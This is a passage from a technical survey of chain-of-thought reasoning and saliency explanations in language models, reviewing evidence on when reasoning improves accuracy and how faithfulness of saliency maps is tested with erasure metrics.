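A version of GPT-3 about 30 times larger than GPT-J scored 73.0% after fine-tuning on answers only. STaR's result also contrasts with that of Wiegreffe and colleagues' T5 model, which lost about six points on these questions when it learned to explain as well as answer. T5 wrote its rationale after the answer and learned from the noisy human explanations in CoS-E, while GPT-J reasoned first and learned only from rationales that had led to correct answers.

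The size of STaR's gain depends on keeping the ten worked examples in the input during fine-tuning, as Zelikman and colleagues did. When the examples were left out, STaR scored 60.9% without hints, almost the same as training on answers only, and 69.9% with hints. The researchers also ran the loop until accuracy levelled off and reported the best result, which probably inflates the score slightly.

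The filter in step 2 also lets some bad rationales through, because a model that guesses among five options is right one time in five. The problem is worse for yes-or-no questions, where a guess is right half the time.

### Large gains in mathematics, small ones elsewhere

By 2024 there were enough experiments to examine which tasks benefit from chain of thought. Sprague and colleagues collected 1,218 comparisons of chain of thought with direct answering from 110 papers at three 2024 conferences. The average gain was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as tracking the state of a list, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8% with chain of thought and 56.1% without.

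They then ran their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets and found the same pattern. Reasoning first raised accuracy by up to 66.9 points on GSM8K but made little or no difference on CommonsenseQA, other commonsense tests or reading comprehension. On commonsense, knowledge and "soft reasoning" datasets, 59 of the 182 combinations of model and dataset showed a statistically significant gain. Nearly half of those were on MMLU and its harder version MMLU-Pro, large collections of exam questions that include mathematics. Many of the others were on StrategyQA and MuSR, which both contain questions written to need several steps. MuSR's questions are about long stories such as murder mysteries.

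A check on MMLU supports the link with calculation. Sprague and colleagues separated out the questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output. That group accounted for up to 95% of the total gain from reasoning before answering.

They also tested whether the written steps help the model plan a solution or carry it out. The model first wrote a plan, such as a short Python program for a maths problem. It then answered straight from the plan, worked through the plan in writing, or passed it to a program that ran it. On many datasets, having a plan accounted for only part of the gain in accuracy. Working through the plan in writing raised accuracy further, and running it on a computer usually gave the highest accuracy. Chain of thought mostly helped the model carry out calculations and keep track of the results, which most CommonsenseQA questions don't require.

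### Models with a reasoning switch

The experiments of 2022 to 2024 mostly used models that had not been trained specifically to reason at length. Developers now train many models to do this with reinforcement learning. The model writes a long chain of thought and an answer, and training makes the reasoning behind correct answers more likely. STaR's filter is a simple approximation of the same idea. Many of these models have a setting that turns the reasoning off, but using it to compare accuracy with and without a rationale has several problems.

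Turning off a model's thinking mode may not stop it from reasoning before it answers. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that on a mathematics competition, Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 4,062 tokens per problem and scored 24% with thinking disabled, compared with 11,394 tokens and 63% with it enabled. The 24% is clearly not the accuracy of a bare answer, so anyone using such a setting should report how much the model wrote in each mode.

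The switch can also change the prompt format or hidden instructions, so *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) bases its main claims on a stricter comparison. It keeps the model and prompt format fixed and stops the reasoning after a set number of tokens, from 64 to 2,048. Any change in accuracy across that range must come from the length of the reasoning.

Giving two methods the same token budget can reverse which one does better. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) compared a model using its thinking block with the same model skipping the block and going straight to a written solution. With equal budgets, skipping the block generally did better on mathematics and coding. At about 3,500 tokens, using the block did better when each method had one attempt, but worse when each had two or more.

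That last comparison uses pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is right. If c of n samples are right, the usual estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. With 2 right answers in 100 samples, pass@1 is 2% but pass@10 is 19%. A high pass@k is useful in practice only if something can pick out the right answer. A computer can do that for a formal proof, but nothing comparable exists for the question about the long hike.

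### Reasoning on and off, by kind of question

Subject to those cautions, newer models still gain most from reasoning on questions that need several steps, but they also gain on some that don't. *Think or Not?* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1-32B with and without thinking on several question sets. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for single facts, without search access. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) asked a Qwen model to find a numbered record in a long text, or to count the records of a given type.

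| Kind of question | Test | Off | On | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | CommonsenseQA | 81.0% | 83.9% | *Think or Not?* |
| Exam questions | MMLU-Pro | 68.0% | 81.1% | *Think or Not?* |
| Multi-step stories | MuSR | 44.7% | 50.8% | *Think or Not?* |
| Single facts | SimpleQA-Verified | 20.6% | 27.9% | Gekhman and colleagues |
| Single facts | EntityQuestions | 45.7% | 56.9% | Gekhman and colleagues |
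| Finding a numbered record | Long text | 13.0% | 97.7% | *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* |
| Counting records | Long text | 32.3% | 96.0% | *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* |

The CommonsenseQA gain is about three points, and most of the thinking behind it was unnecessary. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 448 tokens per question with full thinking. A variant that adjusted how long it thought scored 84.6% with 85 tokens, fewer than the 102 the model wrote with thinking off. The style of reasoning also seems to matter little on this test. *StyleBench* (2025) found that different styles gave similar accuracy, and attributed the limit to what the model knows.

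Reasoning before answering adds little to accuracy on reading comprehension. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, two models from 2025, on 1,037 questions from the American law school entrance test. Thinking added 3.9 points to Opus 4's accuracy on logical reasoning and 0.2 points on reading comprehension. Both models were already above 90%, so they had little room to improve, but that was also true on the logical reasoning questions.

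Reasoning also makes some answers worse, even when it raises average accuracy. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?*, tested Qwen3-32B on seven datasets, including CommonsenseQA, GSM8K and StrategyQA. The model scored 67.8% when told to give only the answer and 83.8% with reasoning. An ideal rule that used reasoning only where the direct answer was wrong would have scored 87.9%. Reasoning therefore corrected wrong answers on 20.1% of the questions and made correct answers wrong on 4.1%. Some changes in both directions were presumably due to chance, because the model sampled its outputs at random.

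### What the written steps add

A language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. This limits how many operations it can perform in sequence before the first word of a direct answer. If it writes an intermediate result first, that result becomes part of the input, and the model can build on it with another pass through all its layers.

In one of Lewis-Lim and colleagues' examples, Martha invites two families of six and three families of four to a party. Eight people are ill, and a quarter of that number have other plans. Asked for only the answer, the model said that 25 people would come. When it reasoned first, it calculated that there were 24 guests and 10 absences, and answered 14. The question about food for a hike requires no intermediate result. A model that associates hikes and food with backpacks can pick the right option without writing out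 that association.

This doesn't explain why reasoning helps with single facts, such as the year someone received an award. To find the cause, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the gain did not come just from being in reasoning mode. Extra computation apparently helped even without content, which Wei and colleagues had not seen when LaMDA wrote dots. The difference may be due to training, since Gemini learned to use its reasoning tokens and LaMDA did not, but the tasks and the amount of filler also differed.

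More filler was not always better. On SimpleQA-Verified, performance improved up to about 2,000 tokens of it and then declined.

The content of the reasoning also helped. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts that Gemini had recalled while reasoning and removed any statement that gave away the answer. With reasoning turned off, the same model did considerably better when given this list of facts than when given meaningless text of the same length. For instance, Gemini gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, but answered correctly when given the list of the other kings.

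They attribute most of the total gain to these recalled facts, but they base this on pass@k with up to 100 attempts. For a single answer, filler alone produced more than three quarters of the improvement. Their results still fit other evidence that the model has the fact but struggles to retrieve it. According to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), among facts that Gemini 3 Pro had stored, thinking improved recall by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 points for popular ones.

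A model can also recall false facts, which make a wrong answer more likely. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of answers were right when every fact in the reasoning was correct, and 32.2% when at least one was false. Hard questions probably cause both false facts and wrong answers, so this comparison exaggerates the effect of the false facts. Gekhman and colleagues still found a gap, though a smaller one, when they compared different attempts at the same question. A bad rationale can therefore lead an explain-then-predict system to a wrong answer, as it could with CAGE.

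*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that longer thinking did not consistently improve accuracy on factual questions across 14 reasoning models, and in some cases led to more invented facts. This seems to contradict the gains above, but the study varied the amount of reasoning, while Gekhman and colleagues tested whether reasoning helps at all. Both results can be right if most of the benefit comes early, as the filler experiment also suggests.

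Since meaningless filler can raise accuracy, a gain from reasoning first is poor evidence that the rationale is faithful.

### When reasoning first lowers accuracy

Reasoning can make answers worse when the quick answer is usually right. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026) had models predict which wrong answer students most often choose. The Thinking version of one model scored 40.2% and the Instruct version 47.9%, although the Thinking version was 3.4 points better on another teaching task. Other differences in how the two versions were trained may have contributed to the lower score. *Entertain, then Cancel* found that thinking makes models read "some" and "or" too literally. Someone who says that some guests have left normally means that others are still there, but a model that thinks about the strict meaning may conclude that all of them could have left.

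The effect varies even within one subject. On the commonsense puzzles in *BrainBench* (2026), extended thinking helped with questions about social intentions but hurt on some questions with tricky wording or simple physics. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested operations on individual characters. Thinking lowered one model's accuracy and made almost no difference to another's on tasks where it was already close to perfect.

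*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions that required reasoning about other people's beliefs. It found that models often worked backwards from the options, looking for a justification for one of them. Making the model reason first and match its conclusion to the options afterwards reduced this. The paper also found that longer reasoning was associated with more errors. This could be because harder questions tend to produce longer reasoning, but limiting the number of thinking tokens also reduced the errors.

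Misleading material in the prompt can reduce or reverse the benefit of reasoning. In *Thinking in a Crowd* (2025), thinking added about 10 points to a Qwen model's accuracy when the prompt contained only the question, but only 2 to 3 points when it also contained misleading information. With two misleading passages, thinking lowered the accuracy of a second model, Hunyuan. A gain measured on questions alone may therefore disappear when retrieved documents are added to the prompt.

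It is less clear how often such losses occur in ordinary use. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes tasks on which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer, but these tasks were designed to find this failure, and it did not appear on standard arithmetic tests.

One remedy is to have the model reason only when that is likely to help. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tried using the model's confidence in its direct answer to decide when to reason. For GPT-OSS-20B, the gap between the probabilities of its two most likely next tokens worked fairly well as a measure of confidence. The model reasoned on 68% of questions and scored 79.1%, compared with 79.9% when it always reasoned. With the same measure, Qwen3-32B still had to reason on every question to match its full accuracy.

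## Feeding saliency back into the model to raise accuracy

Saliency can affect accuracy only if someone feeds it back to the model, so a fair comparison with written rationales has to include that step. Researchers have either put high-scoring words into the prompt or trained the model to rely on marked words. The highlights in CoS-E improved BERT's accuracy, but they came from people who knew the answers.

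### How AMPLIFY works

*Post Hoc Explanations of Language Models Can Improve Language Models* (Krishna, Ma and colleagues, 2023) introduces AMPLIFY, a four-step method that turns saliency scores into short sentences and uses them as the rationales in a prompt.

1. They choose a small proxy model, usually GPT-2 with about 125 million parameters, and fine-tune it on the task. They wanted to improve GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, but computing gradients for models that large is expensive, and outsiders often have no access to them.
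2. They run the large model on questions with known answers and keep the ones it gets wrong. They rank these by how confidently the proxy is wrong too, which is its probability for the wrong label minus its probability for the right one. The top-ranked questions go into the prompt.
3. For each of these questions, they compute input-times-gradient scores on the proxy with respect to the correct answer, and keep the five words with the highest scores.
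4. They put the five words into a fixed sentence, place it between the question and the answer, and join up to ten such examples. The new question comes last.

Suppose GPT-3.5 had answered "house" to the question about the hike. The prompt might then look like this (the keywords are invented):

```
Question: Getting ready for a really long hike, he put the food in what?
Options: recycling center, house, backpack
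The key words: hike, food, long, ready and put are important clues
to predict backpack as the correct answer.
Answer: backpack

[nine more examples in the same form]

Question: Unlike a spider and its many observers, people only have what?
Options: tongues, names, brains, feelings, two eyes
```

GPT-3.5 chose "brains" for the spider question when it used chain of thought. With AMPLIFY, it named "eyes" as the most important clue and correctly chose "two eyes".

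AMPLIFY computes saliency only for the examples, not for the new question. The model reads ten keyword lists derived from GPT-2's gradients, writes its own list for the new question, and then answers. So AMPLIFY handles the new question by explain-then-predict, with keywords as the explanation.

These are some of the results for GPT-3.5. In Snarks, the model has to identify which of two sentences is sarcastic, and in Causal Judgment, it has to decide whether a typical person would say that one thing caused another.

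| Task | Direct answer | Chain of thought | AMPLIFY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snarks | 75.0% | 69.4% | 91.6% |
| Causal Judgment | 57.8% | 63.1% | 76.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.7% | 75.2% | 77.9% |
| Average of seven tasks | 60.8% | 62.9% | 72.7% |

The gain on CommonsenseQA is only about two points. The large percentage gain on Snarks amounts to just six questions, since the percentages fit a test set of 36. On the maths problems in GSM8K, AMPLIFY scored 27.4%, above direct answering at 22.7% but far below chain of thought at 43.5%. This isn't surprising, since a list of keywords contains none of the arithmetic steps.

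### Hard examples or good keywords?

AMPLIFY chooses which example questions go in the prompt as well as adding keywords to them, and nearly all of its gain depended on that choice. When Krishna and colleagues kept the keywords but picked the examples at random, GPT-3.5's average accuracy fell from 72.7% to 62.0%, barely above direct answering. Its score on CommonsenseQA in that test was 72.9%, worse than direct answering.

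It is not quite clear whether the random examples came from all the questions or only from those the large model got wrong. The first seems more likely. Choosing the wrong answers with the lowest confidence scores gave 69.8%, and a random draw from all the wrong answers should have scored between that and 72.7%.

Krishna and colleagues did not report a control that used the same hard examples without keywords, and they did not try random words either. If GPT-3.5 still averaged about 72% without the keywords, the keywords would not be improving accuracy. The number of examples may also have differed between methods, since the set-up for direct answering came from earlier work. Such a difference could affect the comparison, because AMPLIFY's own average rose from 69.4% to 72.6% when the number of examples went from five to ten.

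Several of their other results make it doubtful that the accuracy of the attributions mattered much:

- After fine-tuning, GPT-2 got 29.1% on CommonsenseQA, where chance is 20%, and 47.2% on Snarks, where chance is 50%. AMPLIFY thus gained almost 17 points on Snarks with a proxy that could not do the task at all.
- Choosing the examples whose keywords passed a faithfulness test best gave an average of 69.7%, three points lower than choosing the most confident errors.
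- Fine-tuning GPT-2 did raise GPT-3.5's average, from 65.4% to 72.7%. But GPT-2 also ranks the examples, so fine-tuning may have improved the choice of examples and not the keywords.

### Attribution keywords against written rationales

*Self-AMPLIFY* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2024) computed saliency scores on the model itself instead of a proxy, which was feasible because the models had at most 7 billion parameters. It tested different kinds of rationale in prompts with the same example questions. One kind was a sentence with six keywords from DeepLift, a method that passes each neuron's contribution to the output back to the input words. Another was a three-step rationale that the model wrote after seeing the correct answer.

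They also rebuilt AMPLIFY with BERT as the proxy and ran Auto-CoT, in which the model reasons through the examples without being told the answers. The scores below are for 300 CommonsenseQA questions. Each is the average of two runs, one with examples the model had got right and one with examples it had got wrong.

| Rationale in the examples | Mistral-7B | Zephyr-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
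| None | 61.2% | 54.8% | 54.4% |
| Auto-CoT | 60.3% | 62.0% | 50.0% |
| Keywords from BERT (AMPLIFY) | 62.7% | 64.7% | 55.7% |
| Keywords from the model itself (DeepLift) | 64.5% | 64.0% | 57.0% |
| Written after seeing the answer | 67.0% | 64.5% | 63.0% |

Written rationales did best overall, beating DeepLift keywords by 1.6 to 4.4 points, depending on the model, across all five tasks in the paper. However, the model also follows the format of the examples when it responds to a new question. It writes three steps before answering if the examples had three-step rationales, but only six words if they had keywords. Written rationales may have done better because of this extra reasoning, not because they explained the examples better.

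The comparison with chain of thought is less fair. Auto-CoT puts the model's own answer into each example, even when that answer is wrong. In the runs that used questions the model had got wrong, many of the Auto-CoT examples probably contained wrong answers.

Very small models did not benefit. For Gemma-2B, DeepLift keywords lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 39.7% to 29.5%, and written rationales lowered it to 37.0%.

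### The random-word control

Bhan and colleagues did test random keywords, on Mistral-7B with ten runs per condition. KernelSHAP in this table is a sampling version of SHAP.

| Source of the keywords | CommonsenseQA | Average of five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLift | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| KernelSHAP | 58.6% | 57.5% |
| Words the model named | 60.5% | 57.6% |
| Random words | 57.8% | 54.6% |

The choice of words made a difference of about three points on average, and less on CommonsenseQA, where scores varied between runs by two to four points. Words that the model simply named worked as well as words from two saliency methods, so any sensible choice might have had the same effect. A random list can include words like "the", so a stricter control would use random nouns and verbs, or give each example the keywords from another example. Neither paper reports such a test.

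The ten runs also cast doubt on the earlier table. With examples that Mistral had answered correctly, DeepLift keywords scored 66.7% on CommonsenseQA in the single run but averaged 58.9% over the ten runs, with a standard deviation of 1.8. The ten-run experiment used a smaller sample of questions, which may explain part of the gap. It did not include direct answering, which had scored 60.7% in a single run, so it cannot show whether keywords helped on this test.

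Hard examples did not reliably help these models either. Averaged over the five tasks, when answering directly, Mistral and Gemma-7B scored about four points lower with examples they had got wrong than with examples they had got right, while Zephyr scored about three points higher. This conflicts with AMPLIFY's results, though these models were much smaller than AMPLIFY's and several of the test sets were tiny.

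It is harder to rule out that the keywords hint at the label. The correct label cannot leak in directly, because nobody knows the answer to the new question when writing the prompt. But Bhan and colleagues computed saliency over the options as well as the question, so an example's keywords can include words from the correct option. A model that copies this pattern may list words from the option it already prefers, as GPT-3.5 perhaps did with "eyes", and so give its answer early instead of a reason for it.

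No one appears to have replicated AMPLIFY or Self-AMPLIFY on models from 2025 or 2026. Models that already reason at length before answering may gain nothing from a list of keywords.

The nearest recent result comes from *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025), which does compute attributions for the new question. The task is to find an answer in a passage. Models sometimes answer from memory instead, but even then one attention head focuses on the answer in the passage. Adding the words it focuses on to the prompt improved performance by up to 9% on Vicuna and Llama-3-8B models. This is evidence that saliency can raise accuracy, but the marked words are often the answer itself. The question about the hike has no passage to search, so the method can't help in the same way there.

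Saliency can also help people or programs edit a prompt. *Learning from Prompt itself* (2026) deletes one part of the instructions at a time, measures how the error changes on questions the model got wrong, and uses the results to guide a rewrite.

### Training on highlighted words

Training on marked words usually starts with highlights from people. The model learns to predict the label and to match the highlights at the same time, by minimising

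total loss = label loss + λ × highlight loss

where λ sets how much the highlights count. Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, used two BERT models for this. One marks the important words, and the other sees the marked words and predicts the label. They tested it on MultiRC (whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is right), FEVER (whether a Wikipedia extract supports a claim) and e-SNLI.

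| Dataset | BERT on the full text | Plain training on highlights | Best variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 68.1% | 67.0% | 71.2% |
| FEVER | 90.2% | 90.7% | 91.5% |
| e-SNLI | 89.7% | 87.8% | 90.1% |

Plain training on highlights lowered accuracy on two of the three datasets. The best variants tagged words as important without hiding the rest of the text, and some also marked whole sentences or penalised missed highlights more heavily. Their accuracy gains were statistically significant on MultiRC and FEVER but not on e-SNLI. The gains are probably overstated, because these are the best of up to 72 variants per dataset.

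An experiment by Carton and colleagues suggests that omitting important words lowers accuracy more than including irrelevant ones. On MultiRC, an ordinary BERT model scored 74% when given only the passages that people had highlighted, compared with 68% on the full text. It kept some of this advantage until the researchers had removed about 40% of the highlighted words. Adding the same number of irrelevant words lowered accuracy much less. However, they altered the highlights only after the model was trained, and did not train a model on random highlights.

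Saliency becomes part of training when the highlight loss compares the model's saliency map with human highlights. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) did this for sentiment classification in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, with 15 training runs per condition. When they trained the top layer's attention weights to match the highlights, the score stayed at about 94.3 on the kind of text the model was trained on. Scores on four other review datasets rose by 0.2 to 2.1 points, largely because fewer runs turned out badly.

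The attention map's agreement with human highlights rose from 35.6 to 78.6, but other saliency methods applied to the same model showed little or no change. The model had apparently learned to produce the right attention pattern in its top layer while relying on much the same words as before. When Ferreira and colleagues used a method that covers all the layers and forced a close match, most other saliency maps changed too, but relying on the words people highlight made the classifier worse, and its score on the original test set fell from 94.4 to 91.1. *REFER* (2023) likewise reports that agreement with human highlights on e-SNLI rose from 0.25 to 0.79, while accuracy barely changed, from 90.5% to 90.3%.

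The clearest use of a random control comes from work on answering questions about images. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) studied HINT, which trains a model's gradients to be largest on the parts of an image that people looked at. The test set had a different mix of answers from the training set, so a model that had only learned which answers were common in training would do badly.

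| What HINT trained the model to look at | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary model) | 40.1% |
| Regions people looked at | 48.2% |
| Regions people ignored | 48.0% |
| Random regions | 48.1% |

The eight-point gain came from the extra training, which weakened the model's habit of giving common answers, and not from where people looked. Accuracy on the training set fell from 84.0% to 73.9%. On a dataset where the mix of answers stayed the same, HINT lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%. Studies that train text models on highlights need the same control with random regions, because without it the gain could have been credited to the human attention maps.

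Written explanations can help when they contain information the model could not work out for itself. In *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (Hase and Bansal, 2021), a model retrieved explanations of earlier examples and processed them along with each new input. In an artificial task, the model had to decide which of two numbers appeared more often in a sequence, without being told which two to count. Retrieved explanations that named the numbers raised accuracy from about 62% to 98%. Without explanations, ten times as much training data raised accuracy to only 87%.

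The same method gave no significant gain on e-SNLI or on two tests of identifying how people and things in a sentence are related. On one of these, TACRED, adding explanations to 5,000 training examples raised the score by 0.3 points, while doubling the number of examples to 10,000 raised it by 1.3. Hase and Bansal suggest that explanations help only if they supply relevant information, carry over to new examples and are in a form the model can interpret. Saliency keywords are less likely to meet the first condition because they are all already in the input.

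## Testing whether a saliency map is faithful

Random keywords did almost as well as saliency keywords in Bhan and colleagues' experiment, so a gain in accuracy is poor evidence that a saliency map is faithful. Researchers test faithfulness more directly by removing the highlighted words, which should change the answer if those words determined it.

### The erasure test

1. Run the model on the full input and record its answer and the probability it gives that answer.
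2. Rank the words by their saliency scores and pick the top k.
3. Remove those k words, run the model again, and record the new probability of the original answer.
4. Go back to the full input, keep only the k words, and do the same.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with k words picked at random.

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human highlights, defined two scores for this test. Here p is the probability of the original answer:

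comprehensiveness = p(full input) − p(input without the top words)

sufficiency = p(full input) − p(top words alone)

Higher comprehensiveness is better because it means the model's answer depended on the removed words. Lower sufficiency is better because it means the top words alone were nearly enough to produce that answer. A third measure, the flip rate, is the share of examples whose answer changes after step 3.

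Suppose a map of the hike question ranks "hike" and "food" highest, and k is 2. The options stay in place throughout, and the probabilities are invented.

| What the model reads | backpack | house | recycling center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full question | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Without "hike" and "food" | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Only "hike" and "food" | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Without "long" and "ready" (random) | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

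Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.84 = 0.06. The answer flips to "house". If 40 answers out of 100 flipped, the flip rate would be 40%. Removing the two random words lowers the probability by only 0.01, so the map does well on this question.

The choice of k is awkward. DeYoung and colleagues first set it to the average number of words that people had highlighted in each dataset. They also averaged the scores over several cut-offs, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%. These are the averaged scores for two question-answering datasets:

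| Saliency method | CoS-E comprehensiveness | CoS-E sufficiency | MultiRC comprehensiveness | MultiRC sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.080 | 0.217 | 0.036 | 0.052 |
| Gradient | 0.124 | 0.226 | 0.077 | 0.064 |
| LIME | 0.223 | 0.143 | 0.213 | −0.079 |
| Random | 0.072 | 0.224 | 0.029 | 0.081 |

LIME did best on everything. The random baseline matters most for attention, whose comprehensiveness of 0.080 on CoS-E was only slightly above the 0.072 for random scores.

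Papers use the same metric names for different formulas, so anyone comparing scores should check the definitions. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) reverses the direction of both scores relative to ERASER's. The measures can also give conflicting results. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites a case where the explanations that needed the fewest deletions to flip an answer had the worst sufficiency.

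### Text unlike anything in training

Deleting words from a question can leave a fragment such as "hike food". A model trained only on whole sentences has not seen such fragments, so its output for them may depend on arbitrary factors. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that learns the sentiment of single words. To test it, a researcher replaces the word with a mask, a special token the classifier never saw in training. The classifier's output for the mask depends on things like its random starting weights, yet the researcher measures every importance score against that output.

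Their remedy is to add a second copy of each training example with most of its words removed at random. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets but changed the faithfulness scores a lot. LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 52.0 to 36.3 points on BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, and from 39.8 to 28.6 on MultiRC. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) goes further and makes such training a condition of faithfulness, so an erasure counts only if the model has trained on inputs altered in that way.

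This remedy produces a different model, and Basu and Chakraborty (2026) argue in *ICE* that an auditor needs to know about the model people use. They leave the model unchanged and vary how they remove words, either deleting them or replacing them with words from other examples. They keep the 20% of words that the map ranks highest, measure how much of the prediction is preserved, and do the same for 50 random sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that preserve less of the prediction than the map's words do.

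The method of removal can reverse the result. For attention maps of Llama-3.2 on e-SNLI, the win rate was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with filled gaps. For Qwen on the same task, it was about 77% with either method, and this agreement makes it much better evidence. Filling the gaps usually gave higher win rates than deletion on long film reviews and lower ones on short texts, so neither method is always stricter.

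Basu and Chakraborty also report that saliency maps did worse than random words in 18 of 56 set-ups with deletion. In 16 of those 18, the win rate was between 40% and 50%, so most of these maps were about as good as random words, which is still a poor result.

Hsia and colleagues showed that a faithfulness score can be raised without improving the explanation. They trained a detector to recognise whether a film review was complete, contained only the highlighted words, or was missing them. Complete reviews went to the original classifier. When the highlighted words were missing, the system set its confidence in the original label to zero. The comprehensiveness score for attention rose from 0.18 to 0.89, although the predictions and highlights for ordinary reviews stayed essentially the same. Random highlights scored 0.65 with the detector, compared with 0.38 for LIME without it. An ordinary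 developer would not build such a detector, but a model trained to score well on the test could learn something similar.

### Metrics that favour methods built on deletion

Occlusion scores each word by deleting it, so a test that deletes the top word repeats the measurement that produced its score. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) proved that no method can beat occlusion on how often removing the single top word flips the model's prediction. The same holds for the rank correlation between the scores and the effects of deleting each word separately. LIME also relies on deletion, which may explain part of its lead in ERASER.

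Occlusion scores each word by deleting it alone, which is less of an advantage when the test removes several words at once. In "This movie is great, superb and beautiful", a model may still predict a positive review after any one of the three adjectives is deleted, so occlusion may give all three low scores. On short film-review sentences, occlusion had a comprehensiveness of 0.509, well below LIME's 0.682.

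Zhou and Shah then searched for the word ranking with the best difference between comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Their search tries each word in first place, then adds one word at a time, keeping the 100 best partial rankings. It reached a comprehensiveness of 0.740 and a sufficiency of 0.020, better than every standard method. They conclude that people who accept these metrics should optimise them, and they found no strong evidence that the search was exploiting quirks of the model. The search also did reasonably well on tests where they knew in advance which words mattered.

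Hsia and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite from their own experiment, that these scores stop being useful once people optimise them. The two results are compatible, because Zhou and Shah searched for better explanations of a fixed model, while Hsia and colleagues changed how the model treated erased text. Still, when a deletion-based method beats a gradient method on an erasure test, the result mainly applies to deletion. A test with planted evidence, where the researcher knows which words drive the answer, is a useful additional check.

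### Models that never flip

The imaginary model that always picks the last option would have a flip rate of zero for every saliency map, good or bad.

Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) found this problem in real models in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*. Without fine-tuning, Llama-2, Llama-3 and GPT-3.5 each labelled more than 80% of e-SNLI examples "entailment", and masking every word of the input flipped none of Mistral's or Llama-2's answers. After Mistral was fine-tuned on 5,000 examples, masking every word flipped 68.7% of its answers, masking the top words from input-times-gradient flipped 41.3%, and masking random words flipped 27.0%. Masking the words chosen by the best saliency method also flipped more answers than masking the words that the models themselves named.

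Masking everything is therefore a useful control. If almost no predictions flip, the test cannot rank the maps, and the researcher needs a different prompt, model or dataset.

A low flip rate can also mean that the input contains plenty of evidence. Fayyaz and colleagues found that fine-tuning lowered flip rates when models guessed people's medical specialities from short biographies, a task they already did well. They suggest that the models had learned to use more clues, so the remaining words were often enough to support the same answer. This makes flip rates hard to compare between models.

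### Scores that depend on how many words remain

Some newer tests use the saliency scores to decide which words to keep. A word with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of staying, so a method that gives every word a high score keeps more of the text. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) measured this on film reviews with Llama. Random scores kept 80 words on average, while most of the standard saliency methods kept about 17 to 21. On this test's measure of sufficiency, where higher is better, random scores got 0.132 and the best of those methods got 0.089.

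Huang and Chan correct for this by raising all of a map's scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 average 0.37. Raising them to the power 0.5 gives 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, which average 0.53 and stay in the same order.

With this correction, random scores came last on average sufficiency for both models tested, but they still beat at least two real saliency methods on comprehensiveness for each model. An ordinary erasure test avoids this bias if k is the same for every method, though the ranking of methods may still change with k.

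### The case against trusting saliency by default

Researchers argued longest about attention weights, because they often presented them as explanations. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text word by word. They reasoned that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of importance. On questions about CNN news articles, the rank correlation of attention weights was only 0.20 with gradients and 0.16 with occlusion, where 1 means perfect agreement.

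Jain and Wallace argued that different attention weights should produce different predictions. For one negative film review, the model's attention fell on "waste", but they found other weights that put the attention on "was" and left the prediction the same.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the first finding but not the second. The network learns to compute its attention weights together with everything else, so a trained model would not necessarily produce the weights that were altered by hand for one review. They also object that an explanation need not be unique.

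"Attention is not not Explanation" tested whether a model's attention weights were meaningful by giving them to a simpler model that processed each word in isolation. On sentiment sentences, the simpler model had an F1 score of 0.824 with the original weights and 0.592 with weights from a second network trained to attend differently while making similar predictions. On one medical dataset, however, the second network's weights worked just as well. The paper did not include these tests for question answering.

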